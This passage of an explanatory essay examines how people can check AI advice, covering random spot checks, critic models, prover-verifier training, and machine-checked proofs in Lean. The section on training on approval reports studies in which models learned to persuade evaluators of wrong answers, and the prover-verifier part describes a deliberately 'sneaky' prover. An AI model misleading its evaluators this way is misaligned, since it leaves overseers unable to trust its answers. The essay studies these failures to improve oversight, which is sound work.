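Repeated random checks work well against widespread errors but hardly help against a single wrong entry. Reducing the chance of missing that entry to 5% would take 630 checks, more than three times the number of entries, so the pharmacist would do better to check every entry once. With more checks, the pharmacist is also more likely to mistake a correct entry for a wrong one. After ten checks, the pharmacist would have rejected 40% of the entirely correct tables. In practice, a pharmacist would recheck a failed entry before rejecting the table, which would prevent most of these mistaken rejections.

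Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, in which an organiser checks a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has only ten sessions but must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule must pass 332 random checks to limit the risk of accepting a bad one to 5%, but the organiser has time for only 20.

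A few checks are enough when each one is likely to reveal any error, however small. For example, if a model has multiplied two large grids of numbers (matrices), a person can check the answer without redoing the multiplication. A known shortcut combines the numbers using a random list of zeros and ones, and if even one number in the answer is wrong, it reveals the error at least half the time. Under the paper's assumptions about human reliability, a person who ran five such checks would miss a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a person who redid the whole calculation. If the full calculation were assumed to be half as demanding, the 6.2% would drop to 3.4%.

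Medical and legal advice rarely comes with a test like that, since one wrong fact may affect only one line of a long answer. A critic could help by pointing to that line. If it flags the one wrong dose among the 200, the pharmacist can confirm the error with a single comparison. But the critic may miss other errors, so the pharmacist should also keep checking some entries at random. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar mix for follow-up questions in a conversation, because a model's answers can influence what the person asks next.

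Nobody has tested the procedure with people, but Zhang and colleagues report a looser version in which one language model questioned another. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Sonnet kept its first answer and Haiku accepted it in 67% of the cases where that answer was right and 15% of the cases where it was wrong. On harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 25% and 32%, so the questioning no longer helped Haiku tell right answers from wrong ones. Haiku may not have known enough to pick out the weak points, and a person questioning an AI about an unfamiliar subject could have the same problem.

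### Training AI to give checkable answers

Developers can also train the advising AI to give answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

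The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earned the most reward for solutions that the verifier found convincing and that were correct in its "helpful" role or wrong in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds, and the process repeated. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds.

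The contractors also judged the helpful solutions more quickly and accurately in later rounds, although the training had used only the small model as a stand-in for them. The sneaky solutions became harder for them to catch, but that result comes from a pilot study that may have had design flaws.

This training made the prover substantially more accurate than it had been at the start, but less accurate than the model trained only on right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. The prover's solutions ended up only about as easy to check as they had been before training. The researchers suggest that developers might avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another turn the solution into an explanation that people can follow.

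Training an AI to give clearer answers may help a decision-maker even though it makes the AI less accurate. If clearer answers let a doctor catch more of the AI's errors, the doctor and the AI together could be more accurate than before. But the doctor would have to catch enough extra errors to make up for the ones the training added, and the experiment did not measure this.

The method needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it only on easy ones. It worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow. Nobody knows how to choose a verifier that resembles a tired radiologist or a busy judge.

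A developer could use the same idea to train a critic by rewarding objections that are both correct and easy for a weaker model to confirm. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that critics could be trained on sneaky solutions, much as CriticGPT was trained on bugs that contractors inserted.

### Training on approval

Many developers train models on people's approval, which can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), human evaluators' approval was an imperfect guide to correctness, and models trained on it learned to persuade the evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

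When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, these side effects were smaller and the models answered correctly more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On one task, the explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators tended to say they were unsure. This fits what Kirchner and colleagues found when they trained a model only on correctness. People may rely too much on a model trained for approval and too little on one trained only to be correct.

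Critics trained on people's ratings could have the same problem, because raters can approve an objection for sounding expert even if it is false. The inserted bugs partly protected CriticGPT's training from this, but the contractors had no such help in judging the other problems it reported.

The danger does not seem to depend on this kind of training. In the later fact-checking experiment by Irons and colleagues, simply instructing the AI to justify each answer produced explanations that led people to miss most of the errors. Zhang and colleagues add that even a truthful AI could present its evidence in a way that makes people more likely to check it wrongly. Even if a person checks accurately on average, an AI that has learned what they tend to miss could therefore still mislead them.

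### Arguments with no flaw to point to

Some arguments are hard to check even when every step is clear. Suppose an AI supports a recommendation with an argument of 100 steps, each of which seems 99% likely to be right. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is only about 37%. A critic could correctly warn that the argument probably contains an error, but if it named any particular step as the error, it would almost certainly be wrong.

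A critic may suspect that a long argument is flawed without being able to find the flaw. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which also affects debate. The AI that made the argument may not know where the flaw is either, in which case questioning it doesn't help. The person can't quickly confirm a general warning that there is a flaw somewhere. If they rejected every such argument, they would also reject many right answers that need long arguments.

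Dividing the work of checking an argument among several people may not make the result reliable. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras made some progress by proposing a form of debate in which the opponent estimates how likely each step of an argument is to be true, instead of having to name the false one. They proved that an honest AI can then win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof assumes that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion, which would rule out arguments that are only as good as their weakest step. Zhang and colleagues point out that other recent proofs of this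 kind treat human judgments as correct by definition. Those proofs therefore don't cover people who make mistakes.

### When a computer checks every step

A computer can check a very long argument if the AI writes it in a formal language. *Proof assistants*, programs such as Lean and Rocq, check whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is an ideal job for language models, because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense. The proof assistant rejects the invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

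These proofs can be far too long for anyone to read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took experts months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a version for Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. That version is 13 million lines long, and a computer has checked all of it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the approach to security. Programmers often test software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. This can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none. Anthropic and the company Theorem took existing tests of this kind for 123 open-source libraries and had Claude prove that the tested programs would never crash. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

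The proofs cover 239 test programs and every input smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks. Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code, according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

In Zhang and colleagues' terms, a false claim has almost no chance of passing, and the person can't get the check wrong because the computer does it. People can believe the proofs are valid without trusting Claude or a critic of Claude, but they still have to trust the proof assistant and the assumptions behind the proofs. Anthropic's proofs describe programs compiled for one type of processor, running on a simplified model of the Linux operating system. The same library compiled for an ordinary laptop is a different program, so the proofs do not directly cover it.

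The software around a proof can also contain mistakes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (a blog post on kirancodes.me) describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The test found a memory error in the software that Lean programs need to run. The proof of zlib was not at fault, but anyone using the program would still have been exposed to the error.

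It is harder to check whether the proved statement is the one people wanted. A proof that a hospital's dose calculator never crashes does not show that it calculates the right dose. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easy to produce, the main difficulty is stating what the software should do. They work for a company that sells help with writing such specifications, but others report the same experience. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into the definitions and statements, which people had to review dozens of times. Reviewing them for a complete cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument by hand.

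An AI critic or interpreter might help here by looking for a case that satisfies the formal statement but that no sensible person would accept, such as a dose calculator that meets its specification by always recommending zero. A pharmacist who can't read Lean would recognise that mistake immediately.

### Which critical decisions allow this

Few of the decisions in the earlier experiments could come with a proof, because nobody can write down a formal rule that separates cancers from harmless spots on a mammogram or determines whether a defendant will return to court. Zhang and colleagues likewise limit their procedure to claims that are definitely true or false and that the person has some way to check. They exclude contested judgments and questions for which the evidence isn't available.

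But many decisions have parts that follow explicit rules. A computer can check whether a prescription exceeds a maximum dose, whether a lawyer has missed a filing deadline, or whether an applicant's recorded income is low enough for a benefit. These checks usually need only ordinary software, not a language model or a formal proof. Software that recalculated each risk score could have caught the technical fault at the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline. It could not have shown whether a correctly calculated score reflected the danger to the child.

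Even a perfect check can give the wrong result if the facts it starts from are wrong or incomplete. Software can guarantee that a prescription avoids every allergy in the patient's record, but it can't guarantee that the record is complete, so somebody still has to ask the patient about other allergies.
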